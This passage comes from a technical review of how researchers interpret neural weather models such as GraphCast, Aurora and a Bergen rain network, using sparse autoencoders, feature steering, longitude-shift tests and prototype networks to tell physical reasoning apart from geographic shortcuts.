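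Each direction is a feature. In the example, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k = 1. The cyclone's numbers give activations of 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder keeps only the 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly the original. Moist air gives activations of 3, 0 and 1.8, so the autoencoder keeps the first feature instead. Each of the three kinds of weather has its own feature, although the node has only two numbers.

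In general, if v is the list of numbers at a node, aⱼ the activation of feature j, dⱼ its direction and b a constant, then

v ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

with at most k activations above zero. Training adjusts the directions until the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Nobody tells the autoencoder what a cyclone is. It also processes one node at a time without knowing where the node is, so a feature can only mark a place if GraphCast's own numbers reveal the location.

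MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained autoencoders on GraphCast's activity for 40 years of ERA5 maps, which gave them 2.39 billion node states per layer. Their main autoencoder covers layer 8, halfway through the processor, and has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 can be active at a node. The method also works on other model designs. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) describes one autoencoder for each of the 48 processor blocks in a version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution.

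### Matching features to known weather

To find out what the features correspond to, MacMillan and Ouellette used a public dataset in which volunteers had outlined tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) and blocking events, in which a stationary high diverts the usual westerly flow. For each feature, they fitted a simple formula that converts its activation at a node into the probability that the node lies inside a cyclone. They then scored the result by F1, which combines precision and recall:

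F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best feature (3243) scored 0.48, while the best of GraphCast's 512 original numbers scored 0.01. The feature was active in all the major cyclone basins and followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021.

This is stronger evidence than the association rate for the Bergen rain network, because F1 also falls when a feature is active where there is no storm. Only about one node in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone. A feature that marked a fixed 1% of the globe would have a precision of about 1% even if every cyclone fell inside that area, and its F1 would be about 0.02. A score of 0.48 therefore rules out a feature that only marks the tropical oceans.

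The results for other kinds of weather were weaker. MacMillan and Ouellette found features that matched atmospheric rivers, but one of GraphCast's original numbers did nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.30. They suggest this is because atmospheric rivers closely follow the moisture in the air. No feature matched blocking events well; the best F1 was about 0.1.

Two more features followed the seasonal spread and retreat of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast has no sea-ice input, so the researchers suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation. Because GraphCast receives temperature and the time of year, a feature for cold polar seasons could produce a similar match. Comparing the same month in years with unusually large and small amounts of ice would help distinguish a sea-ice feature from a cold-season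 one.

Some features combined place with weather or time of day. One was active over the Amazon, Africa and Indonesia during their daylight hours, and another followed surface heating in deserts as it moved with the seasons.

MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and seasonal cycles too, so these cycles can come from the input and don't show that GraphCast learned anything. Most of its strongest features picked out particular regions, whereas those of the trained model looked much more like weather. They made this comparison by eye and report no cyclone score for the random model.

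### Different autoencoders, different features

A feature depends on the autoencoder as well as on GraphCast. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* reports on five autoencoders trained on layer 8 from different random starts. The best cyclone feature had a median F1 between 0.345 and 0.512, here measured against the area of strong wind around each storm. The features that matched cyclones, and their ranking, changed from one autoencoder to the next. Information about position, intensity and pressure was always spread over several features, so removing one feature may leave much of it in place.

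The researchers also took the best cyclone feature in each layer and compared the same feature with the storm's position at the time of the input and six hours later. In the first seven layers, the feature typically matched the present position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the later position better, even though the researchers had selected it for matching the present one. This shift would be expected if GraphCast moves the storm forward as it computes the forecast, but not if the feature were fixed to a region.

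The best feature responded only weakly to Hurricane Dorian in 2019 until the storm became organised. The researchers also point out that a match does not show that GraphCast uses the feature. Testing that requires changing the feature and running the forecast again.

### Changing the cyclone feature

MacMillan and Ouellette did this with feature 3243. At every node, they replaced GraphCast's numbers v with

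v′ = v + γad

where a is the feature's activation at that node and d its direction. Setting γ = 0.1 strengthens the feature by 10%, and γ = −0.1 weakens it by 10%. Where the feature is inactive, nothing changes. They applied the change in layer 8 at each of 40 six-hour steps, starting on 28 August 2021 as Hurricane Ida began to intensify rapidly.

Higher values of γ produced a stronger storm and lower values a weaker one. At the highest value, 0.5, the storm grew out of control and became unphysical. At the other settings, it followed roughly the same path and weakened after landfall. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

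MacMillan and Ouellette worried that the feature might respond only to strong rotation and not represent a whole storm, so they checked whether the wind in the altered forecasts still balanced the pressure difference around the storm's centre, a balance that FourCastNet's storms lacked near their centres. It did when they changed the feature moderately. But the later layers may restore this balance after almost any edit, and they leave that question open. They also don't report changing unrelated features by the same amount, which would show whether the result is specific to the cyclone feature.

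### Convection and vorticity in seven storms

Gu and Last used the same autoencoder but added controls. They studied features linked to two processes that strengthen tropical cyclones: deep convection, in which warm, moist air rises in tall clouds, and low-level vorticity, the spin of air near the surface.

To label a feature, they calculated which weather variable was most unusual at the nodes where it was active. They then shifted the feature's map to 127 other longitudes, without rerunning GraphCast, and kept the label only if the match at the real longitude was clearly better than at the others. In artificial data with no true matches, this procedure labelled only 2.7% of features.

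This control removes most chance matches, but it can't separate place from weather. "Unusual" here means unusual compared with the whole globe, so a feature that was always active over the Amazon could be labelled "humid". Sliding its map over the Atlantic or the Sahara would weaken the match and seem to confirm the label. Comparing the feature with the weather at the same place on other dates would avoid this.

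Their experiments handle location better. They changed each activation a to

a′ = a + (c − 1) × max(a − a₀, 0)

where a₀ is the feature's typical activation at the same place and time of year on days without a storm. Suppose a = 5 and a₀ = 2. Setting c = 0 resets the activation to 2, c = 1 leaves it at 5, and c = 2 raises it to 8. The usual contribution of place and season stays the same, and only the excess that comes with the storm changes.

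Gu and Last ran four-day forecasts of seven cyclones that intensified rapidly, resetting features at every step within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position. Resetting the convection feature reduced the deepening (the fall in central pressure) by a median of 2.5 hPa, and resetting the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Resetting control features that are active about as often worldwide reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa.

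The controls are weak because the control features were only about 2% as active inside the storms as the convection features, so resetting them was a much smaller change. A random change as large as resetting the convection features would be a fairer comparison, but Gu and Last ran that control only for a group of three convection features, not for the two single features tested here. There is still good evidence that the two features affect storm strength, since the storms weakened when only the storm-related activity was removed.

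### Improvements chosen in hindsight

GraphCast tends to underpredict how much rapidly intensifying cyclones deepen, so Gu and Last also tried strengthening the features. They tested values of c up to 3 and measured the error in each storm's minimum pressure against ERA5. At the best value of c for each storm, the median error reduction was 51% for convection and 42% for vorticity.

A forecaster couldn't have chosen those values, because finding the best one requires knowing how the storm developed. The best setting for convection was 1.25 for Typhoon Haiyan but 3 for Hurricane Michael. Using 3 for Haiyan would have raised the error from 1.8 to 9.6 hPa.

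Gu and Last therefore repeated the calculation with a leave-one-out test, choosing for each storm the setting that worked best on the other six. They also compared the results with bias correction, a standard method that needs no access to the model's internal features. It corrects each forecast by the average pressure error of the other six at the same lead time. The table shows the errors in hPa.

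| Storm | Unmodified | Convection | Vorticity | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida, 2021 | 8.87 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael, 2018 | 6.40 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen, 2020 | 4.87 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni, 2020 | 4.71 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan, 2013 | 1.81 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia, 2015 | 6.56 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma, 2005 | 11.37 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
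| Median | 6.40 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

Strengthening convection no longer helps and instead gives a higher median error than the unmodified forecast. The vorticity result depends much less on hindsight. The leave-one-out test gave c = 3 for every storm, and the median reduction is still 42% with that setting. But 3 was the highest value tested, so the best setting may be higher.

Bias correction had a slightly lower median error than the vorticity feature and did better on four of the seven storms. Gu and Last note that the comparison favours bias correction because it adjusts only one reported number, while changing a feature alters the whole forecast storm.

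The choice of storms also makes improvement easy. All seven intensified rapidly, and GraphCast makes such storms too weak, so almost any change that deepened them would reduce the error. Applying c = 3 to cyclones that stayed weak would show whether it also creates false alarms. The storms are also too weak in ERA5, the target, where their minimum pressure is more than 40 hPa higher than in the best measurements.

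A smaller test in the Southern Hemisphere is more relevant to geographic shortcuts. Gu and Last doubled the storm-related activity of the convection group in five cyclones there. The error fell by 5 to 70% in four cyclones and rose by 9% in the fifth. The same features therefore affect storms in both hemispheres, which would be unlikely if they represented one particular region.

### Shifting the weather to other longitudes

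Features that are active in only one region are harder to interpret. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) trained an autoencoder on SONNY, a smaller global weather model, and ranked the features by how concentrated their average activity was in one area. One was labelled a "European heatwave" feature because it was active over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave. Another was active over the western Pacific and peaked during Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018.

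Ranking features this way favours those tied to a place. The European feature might respond to heatwaves anywhere, to heatwaves only in Europe, or to something else about western Europe that was strong that day. Cheon also changed individual features, which altered temperature forecasts by up to 3°C. This shows that the features affect the forecast, but not whether they respond to the weather or the place.

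Gu and Last developed a test that addresses this question directly. They shifted GraphCast's input weather east–west by 45, 90, 135, 180 and 270 degrees and recorded each feature's new activation map. If the feature follows the weather, its map should shift by the same angle. If it is fixed to the grid, the map should stay where it was. Their score is

s = corr(new map, original map) − corr(new map, shifted original map)

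where corr is the correlation between two maps. If the new map has a correlation of 0.9 with the original and 0.1 with the shifted original, s is 0.8 and the feature has stayed in place. Correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 would give −0.7, which means that the feature has moved with the weather.

They call a feature grid-locked if s is at least 0.5 for all five shifts, and six features qualified. They left out any shift that would make a feature's pattern line up with itself. For example, a pattern that repeats every 90 degrees looks the same after a 90-degree shift whether it moved or not.

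The test improves on the method of MacMillan and Ouellette, who identified grid-locked features from average maps that resembled GraphCast's mesh. An average map can show where a feature is usually active, but not how its activity would change if the weather moved.

The count of six grid-locked features out of 4,096 doesn't measure how much location information GraphCast contains. A feature with a score of 0.4 may depend heavily on place and still not be counted. Location can also show up in other ways. Tempest and colleagues found that one of the 512 original numbers in a smaller version of GraphCast was often strongly active over most of Africa. Another autoencoder might also have more or fewer grid-locked features.

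### Moving the weather without the continents

Gu and Last describe shifting "the atmospheric input", such as wind and temperature, but don't say whether they also shifted GraphCast's land and terrain maps and incoming-sunlight values. The table shows how the meaning of the result depends on this.

| What the feature responds to | Only the weather moves | Land, terrain and sunlight also move | Longitude labels move as well |
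|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Land, terrain or sunlight | Stays | Follows | Follows |
| The longitude label of a node | Stays | Stays | Follows |
| The connections of the mesh | Stays | Stays | Stays |

If Gu and Last moved only the weather and left the land maps in place, a feature that detects the Himalayas from the terrain map would look grid-locked, even though mountains do affect the weather. They show one feature that has a fixed pattern over land but count it as not grid-locked. They may have moved the land maps too, or the feature may detect land from the weather, for example from large daily temperature changes.

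Shifting the weather while leaving the continents in place also creates impossible combinations of weather and terrain. A 90-degree shift can put desert air over an ocean, or a winter storm over a mountain range it would never have crossed intact. A feature may then change because the combination is strange, not because the feature depends on longitude. The problem is probably greatest near the ground. *PEAR* (2025), which tests how consistently neural weather models respond to rotated weather, reports that the inconsistency decreases with altitude and attributes this to the weaker influence of land. Features that respond mainly to upper-level winds might therefore be safer to test this way.

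Moving the fixed maps along with the weather avoids most of the problem. *Low-Rank Clebsch--Gordan Coupling for Equivariant Spherical Forecasting* (2026) uses such a test on whole forecasts:

E = R⁻¹G(Rx, Rc) − G(x, c)

where G is the model, x the weather, c the constant maps and R a rotation. The test rotates all the inputs, makes a forecast, rotates the forecast back and subtracts the ordinary one. A model that treats every position alike gives E = 0. SFNO, the successor to FourCastNet, left a clear spatial pattern in E, so it treats positions differently even when land and terrain move with the weather.

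The same procedure would work for GraphCast's features. To separate the last two rows of the table, a researcher could also relabel the longitudes of the mesh nodes. A feature that still stayed in place would have to depend on the mesh itself.

The test is harder to apply to the Bergen network because it predicts rain for one fixed region. If the weather over Norway is moved to Canada, the predicted probability of rain in Norway should change whether the network follows storms or reads a fixed box. Shifting the weather could show whether the network's early filters follow the storm, but not whether its final layers use the storm's path.

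### What happens without a grid-locked feature

Gu and Last then tested whether GraphCast uses its grid-locked features. They set each one to zero throughout 48-hour forecasts from six dates in 2020 and measured the global error in the height of the 500 hPa surface. Removing one grid-locked feature raised the error by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Removing the land feature, which covers a similar area, had almost no effect. Many other grid-locked features also mattered less, especially those covering smaller areas.

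GraphCast's forecasts therefore depend on at least one feature that doesn't follow the weather. Gu and Last conclude that a feature can be important without a recognisable physical meaning. They suggest this one may be a shortcut, but it could also be an artefact of GraphCast's design or a way to move information between regions.

An artefact is plausible because GraphCast's mesh combines coarse and fine versions, which gives some nodes many more connections than others. Three-quarters of the nodes appear only in the finest version and have six short connections each. The 12 nodes of the coarsest version, which Tempest and colleagues describe, appear in all seven versions and have 35 connections each, some of them thousands of kilometres long. The two groups receive different amounts of information, so their internal numbers could differ even when the weather is the same.

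Models without such a mesh also show traces of their design. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* reports fine checkerboard patterns and larger tiles in the successive changes that Aurora and a smaller model, ArchesWeather, make to a forecast. The researchers link these patterns to how the models divide up the map, and ask whether they would shrink in larger or better-trained models.

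Removing an artefact can do harm if the feature is nearly constant, because the later layers have learned to work with that constant present. Suppose a feature always adds 4 to some value and the next layer always subtracts 4. The feature carries no information, but setting it to zero makes every result wrong by 4. Gu and Last matched their controls for coverage and for connections in the mesh, but not for how strongly the features were active, so the 19% could partly reflect the loss of a large constant.

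A better test would replace the feature at each node with its average activation there. If the error then returned to normal, GraphCast would need only a constant value at each node, not the feature's day-to-day changes. That constant could still encode where the node is or how it is connected, so the test wouldn't rule out a shortcut. If the error stayed high, the feature would have to carry information about the day's weather, even though it is always active in the same places.

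Gu and Last also consider whether grid-locked features help carry information between distant regions, since the nodes do this through their connections. If so, removing such a feature should weaken the distant effects of a change in a storm. In a preliminary test, they strengthened the vorticity feature with and without a grid-locked feature, and the effects were almost the same. This counts against the idea, but they tested only one grid-locked feature.

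To show that the feature is a geographic shortcut, researchers would need evidence that GraphCast uses it instead of the weather. Removing the feature raises global error, but that would also happen if GraphCast used location to interpret the weather correctly. A more direct test would remove the feature and repeat the small change to a storm. If GraphCast had been using the feature in place of the weather, its forecast should respond to that change at least as strongly as before.

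Developers can also reduce a model's dependence on location during training. *WeatherFormer* (2024) describes training on weather maps shifted by random distances in longitude, so that the model doesn't overfit to the fixed grid. But if the land and terrain stay in place, this could teach the model to ignore the real effects of mountains and coasts. *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) describes regional models that receive maps of land and terrain but no coordinates, so that they apply the same physics everywhere. GraphCast would still have an uneven mesh without its coordinates, so running the shift test on a version trained without coordinates would show which of its six grid-locked features come from the mesh.

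## What researchers accept as convincing evidence

Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence a model needs before anyone should trust it: relevance maps, altered storms or internal features. The Bergen team and its first referee disagree partly because they want the evidence to support different claims.

### Many predictions that agree with physics

Guillaume-Castel and colleagues describe researchers building trust in a neural network in stages. Explaining the network's predictions makes them credible, and credibility eventually leads to trust. In their view, a prediction gains credibility when it relies on weather that a meteorologist would also consider relevant, even if nobody knows what each layer of the network does.

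The best argument for this position is that researchers test each prediction separately and in several ways. An average map can look sensible even if many individual maps do not. In the Bergen results, relevance usually lay near a cyclone at short lead times, and the matched cyclones were also unusually deep and further upstream at longer lead times. The team grants that this shows alignment, not cause, but argues that consistent patterns across many events can provide several lines of evidence for a physical explanation.

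The number of predictions helps less than it seems to. Suppose a storm-following network would produce a match with probability p and a fixed-region network with probability q. If the predictions are independent, n matches favour the storm-following explanation by a factor of

(p / q)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.45, ten matches give a factor of about 1,000. If p and q are both 0.9, the factor is 1 no matter how many matches there are. A network that uses a separate fixed region for each lead time might match about as often as one that follows storms, and researchers then could not distinguish the two even with 5,880 predictions.

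### Knowing what the parts of a model do

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, want researchers to look inside the model instead. They distinguish three levels of understanding: instrumental (how well a model did on a test), statistical (how its inputs relate to its outputs) and component-level (which part of the model caused a success or a failure). They count relevance maps and tests that delete part of the input as statistical understanding.

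O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that a relevance map can look physically sensible and still have little to do with how the model reached its prediction. They also point out that explanation methods often disagree, citing a 2022 study in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had run into such disagreement in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to an online part of the study, people either settled the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

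Researchers take their standard of evidence from climate modelling. In the early 1990s, several physics-based climate models implied that the ocean carried heat partly northward in the Southern Hemisphere, when it should have carried it towards the pole. Peter Gleckler and colleagues suspected the simulated clouds, because the models differed considerably in how clouds affected the Earth's energy balance. When they replaced the simulated cloud effects with observed ones and repeated the calculation, the heat flowed towards the pole. This showed modellers that the cloud effects were the part to fix.

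O'Loughlin and colleagues give a similar example from neural forecasting. An early version of FourCastNet became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced the instability to the Fourier transform, which breaks a weather map into waves. The standard version treats the map as a flat sheet whose opposite edges join, which goes wrong at the poles. They switched to waves that fit a sphere, and the new model, SFNO, stayed stable for up to a year. A relevance map would have helped little, because the fault was in an assumption about geometry, not in the choice of inputs.

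This is a strong argument for understanding a model's components in order to repair it. Such understanding may not show whether the model relies on physical features or on location. Knowing why SFNO is stable, for example, does not show whether its forecast of a cyclone depends on the cyclone's structure or on where such cyclones usually go.

The same gap appears in their example of a network that imitates convection for a climate model. Tom Beucler and colleagues added layers that force the output to conserve energy and water. An unconstrained network was the most accurate in a climate like that of its training data, but did worse than the constrained one in a climate 4°C warmer. The unconstrained network typically violated the conservation laws by about 21 watts per square metre in the first climate and 550 in the second (the square roots of its average squared violations, 458 and about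 300,000). The added layers reduced these errors practically to zero, so researchers know exactly which part of the network is responsible for the improvement. But a network can conserve energy perfectly and still infer rain from the season.

Their third example is closer to the experiments on GraphCast. David Bau and colleagues found groups of units that controlled trees or doors in a network that generates pictures, and showed this by switching the units off. By that standard, showing that a stronger cyclone feature in GraphCast produces a stronger storm is a step towards component-level understanding. However, the feature is a less definite component than a layer, since another autoencoder may find a different feature.

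O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that even in climate models the parts interact, so their separate effects do not add up, and that a reliable statistical relationship can sometimes be more useful than knowing what one component does. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues offer physical consistency as an alternative basis for credibility. Researchers could also combine physical consistency checks with the study of components, since a prediction that matches no cyclone would be a sensible place to start looking for a faulty component.

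### A second region or an operational model

The anonymous first referee of the Bergen preprint praised its methods and called its results extensive, but objected to its claim. The referee thought the preprint would mainly need rewriting if it was meant as a study of Norwegian rain. If it was meant to introduce a general method, the referee wanted at least one more case study, preferably with a trained global model of the kind that weather services run, because one region and one simple network of an outdated type could not validate the method. The referee also thought the broader conclusion, that networks can learn physical relationships, repeated what others had published since 2020.

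The team deliberately chose a simple case. One kind of weather system causes most heavy rain in Western Norway, so it is fairly clear what the network should respond to, and a small network is easier to train and explain. These are good reasons to start in Norway, but results from there do not show that the method would work where the weather is more complicated.

Guillaume-Castel and colleagues expect to need another attribution method for global forecasters, because LRP does not suit every design. The referee disagreed, replying that extensions of LRP exist for almost every type of network and should cover most of the large weather models. The study of the Great Storm of 1987 applied LRP to Aurora, which supports the referee for at least one of those models.

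A second test case would add the most evidence if the method could fail it. Another stormy coast might give the same high association rate and leave the same doubt about fixed regions. The Bergen team suggests West Africa, where heavy rain comes from a combination of thunderstorm clusters, waves in the easterly winds and the monsoon. The method would have to find the right combination for each day, so relevance near only one of these features would not be enough.

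The referee also wondered why the discussion singles out neural networks. Anyone who analyses the output of a physics-based model has to ask whether a finding reflects the atmosphere or a bias in the model. O'Loughlin and colleagues make the related point that climate models can get the right answer for the wrong reasons.

### Giving the network only the storm

Some researchers would rather design an interpretable network than check a black box afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the general case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes, even for images.

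Storm-centred inputs are the simplest way to withhold location from a weather network. An algorithm finds a storm and cuts out a square of the map centred on it, and the network receives only that square. If a storm in Oklahoma and one in Nebraska look identical in their squares, the network must give them the same probability.

*Interpretable deep learning for spatial analysis of severe hailstorms* (2019) applies this idea to hail. In *Understanding What Deep Learning Has Learned about Tornadoes* (2020), Lagerquist, McGovern and colleagues used storm-centred radar images to predict whether a tornado would occur in the next hour.

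The design removes coordinates, but the remaining inputs can still indicate place and season. Air near the Gulf of Mexico is usually more humid than air over the high plains, and temperatures differ between April and August. A network could learn to associate certain background air with hail and make little use of the storm itself, so researchers still have to examine what it learned. In the hail study, the network responded to air that cools quickly with height and to changes of wind with height that favour wide updraughts. Both fit what meteorologists know about how hail grows. Different neurons also responded to different types of storm.

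A storm-centred input would discard too much for forecasting Norwegian rain. The forecast depends on whether a cyclone will reach the coast, and a square centred on the cyclone does not show how far away the coast is. A researcher could add the distance and direction to Bergen as two extra numbers, which would restore location in a form that is easy to vary in a test.

The network would also have to combine the cyclones on the map. If cyclone i has a chance pᵢ of bringing heavy rain, and the chances are independent, the overall probability is

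P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Two cyclones with chances of 30% and 10% give a combined chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%. But a cyclone that has not formed yet has no square, so five or six days ahead, such a network would often have nothing relevant to use. The Bergen network can at least use the conditions in which a cyclone might develop.

### Networks that display their location weights

Barnes, Barnes and colleagues (2022), in *This Looks Like That There*, kept location in the model and made its influence visible. Their network compares a weather map with prototypes, which are pieces of maps from particular days in the training data. It makes a prediction in four steps:

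1. Convolutional layers turn the map into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers for each cell.
2. The network measures how similar each cell is to each prototype.
3. It multiplies each similarity by that prototype's location weight for the cell, and keeps the highest result for each prototype.
4. It adds up the results as points for each class, using a further set of weights, and chooses the class with the most points.

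If d is the distance between the numbers for a cell and those for a prototype, the similarity is approximately

s = log(1 + 1/d²)

A close match with d² = 0.25 scores about 1.6, and a poor one with d² = 4 scores about 0.2. If the close match occurs where the location weight is 3, its score becomes 4.8, but where the weight is 0.1, it becomes 0.16. A user can print the location weights as a map to see where each pattern counts. Unlike a relevance map, these weights are part of the model's calculation.

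Barnes and colleagues first tested the network on artificial maps. Each map belonged to one of three classes, depending on whether the anomalies in particular quarters of the map were positive or negative. The network classified 96% of the maps correctly, compared with 98% for an ordinary convolutional network. A version without location weights got 32%, about the same as guessing.

They then used it to identify the phase of the Madden–Julian oscillation, the travelling region of tropical rain that Toms, Kashinath and colleagues had also studied. Choosing among eight phases and an inactive class, the network was right 73% of the time, while a version without location weights never exceeded 30%. It classified 14 October 2008 as phase 2 largely because the winds and cloud over the western Indian Ocean resembled those of 18 November 1914. This design seems to lose little accuracy. The ordinary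 network was right only 58% of the time in the main run, but it was slightly better more often than not when the researchers repeated the comparison with other random starts.

This design restricts what the network can learn. The location weights are the same for every input, so each prototype matches a particular pattern in a fixed region. A Norwegian version might display one region for rain tomorrow and another for rain in three days. That would answer the question the Bergen maps leave open, but only because the design determines the answer in advance. The network could still distinguish a low-pressure system heading for Norway from one heading for Greenland if it had a separate prototype for each and the surrounding winds looked different.

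*Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) points out another restriction. All the input variables share one set of location weights, so a pattern in the wind and a pattern in the cloud have to occur in the same place. This could be a problem for cyclones, whose lowest pressure and strongest winds are about 500 km apart, unless each piece of map is large enough to contain both. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) gives each variable its own prototypes. In one test example, the class depended only on a digit on the right side of the second of three images. The new network found the digit, while a version with shared prototypes misclassified the example.

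The displayed region can also be misleading. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that earlier prototype networks appear to compare small parts of a picture, such as a bird's head, but that each comparison draws on the whole picture. The problem is probably smaller for Barnes and colleagues, who outline the full area that feeds each prototype. Their networks also have only two or three convolutional layers before the prototype stage, and a deeper network would be more exposed to the problem.

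Prototypes are also hard to add to a global forecaster. Bommer and colleagues note that researchers can apply attribution methods to any trained network, whereas built-in explanations require changing its design. Rudin concedes that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones. The version with location weights also chooses between a few classes, while GraphCast outputs millions of numbers. Barnes and colleagues list numerical predictions as future work.

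### Judging a model by the expected answer

All these approaches depend at some point on a person recognising a sensible answer. The Bergen team decided in advance that relevance should lie on cyclones. The hail researchers found their network reassuring because its results agreed with theories of hail growth. Even the cloud diagnosis in the climate models was convincing partly because meteorologists already knew how clouds could affect the heat entering the ocean.

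*Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (2024) says the reasons for explaining a model include checking that its logic agrees with known mechanisms and discovering new ones. These aims conflict if researchers treat disagreement with known mechanisms as an error, because a real discovery would then fail the check.

In phase 1, the cloud and rain are over the Indian Ocean, so Barnes and colleagues expected the tropical prototypes to lie there. Most were over the central Pacific instead. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that the network might be detecting winds from an event that was forming or an earlier one that was decaying.

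The network's use of the Pacific in phase 1 was unexpected, but its accuracy was roughly 70 to 80% in every phase, so the information it used there was apparently useful. This may be because the index that defines the phases combines cloud and wind from all around the tropics, including Pacific winds. Removing those winds from the input would show whether the network depends on them for phase 1.

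The Bergen method could penalise a good network in the same way. If a network sensibly bases a prediction at long lead times on a band of low-level wind where a cyclone is about to form, the method counts this as a failure to match, just as it would if the network had relied on the season.

Researchers also accept an answer too easily when they expect it. A meteorologist who sees relevance on a deep Atlantic low has little reason to keep looking, even though a model that always relies on the same fixed area could have produced the same map. It would help to write down beforehand what maps to expect from both a model that uses physical features and one that uses a geographic shortcut.

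When a neural weather model relies on a pattern that researchers don't recognize, the fairest tests are those whose results don't depend on whether the pattern looks right. Researchers can alter or remove the pattern to see whether the forecast depends on it, then check whether the pattern still predicts rain in years and regions outside the training data. They can also put the pattern into a physics-based model and see whether rain follows. If the pattern passes all these tests, its unfamiliarity is a poor reason to reject it.

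### What a known-answer benchmark can transfer

A known-answer benchmark reduces the dependence on expectation, but it matters what is known. In the additive test function of Mamalakis and colleagues, the known answer is how much each input contributes to the output. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues also call their task a benchmark, but their known answer is that cyclones cause most of the heavy rain, which is a fact about the atmosphere and not about the network. If the relevance map had not highlighted the cyclones, it might have been wrong, or it might have been right about a network that used something else.

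*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests explanation methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a drastically simplified model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here σ, ρ and β are constants. The equations give the exact sensitivities. The rate of change of x does not depend on z, so if the network has learned the equations, a method that reports an influence of z on that rate is wrong. The effect of x on the rate of change of y is ρ − z. With the usual value ρ = 28, this is 8 when z is 20 and −7 when z is 35, so increasing x can raise or lower the rate of change of y depending on z. An additive function cannot test for this dependence on another variable.

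Failure on such a problem is fairly good evidence that a method will also fail on larger models. If it gets the sign of an effect wrong with three variables, there is little reason to believe its signs for GraphCast. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* argues that researchers can often apply external tests of this kind to new models soon after publication, which is useful when models change every few months.

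A good score is much weaker evidence of how a method will perform on GraphCast. GraphCast has vastly more inputs, they are strongly correlated, and a forecast passes through the model many times. A method could handle three variables perfectly and still fail under those conditions. O'Loughlin and colleagues add that scores for explanation methods themselves provide only statistical understanding, because they use one set of input–output relationships to assess another.

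A closer benchmark would put a known shortcut into a real forecaster. Researchers could train a small global model on data with artificial rain added in one region on fixed calendar dates, regardless of the weather. The model could predict that rain only from place and date, so a sound method should attribute it to those inputs rather than to nearby storms. The grid, the weather and the type of network would be realistic, but the test would cover only the kinds of shortcut that researchers had thought to plant.
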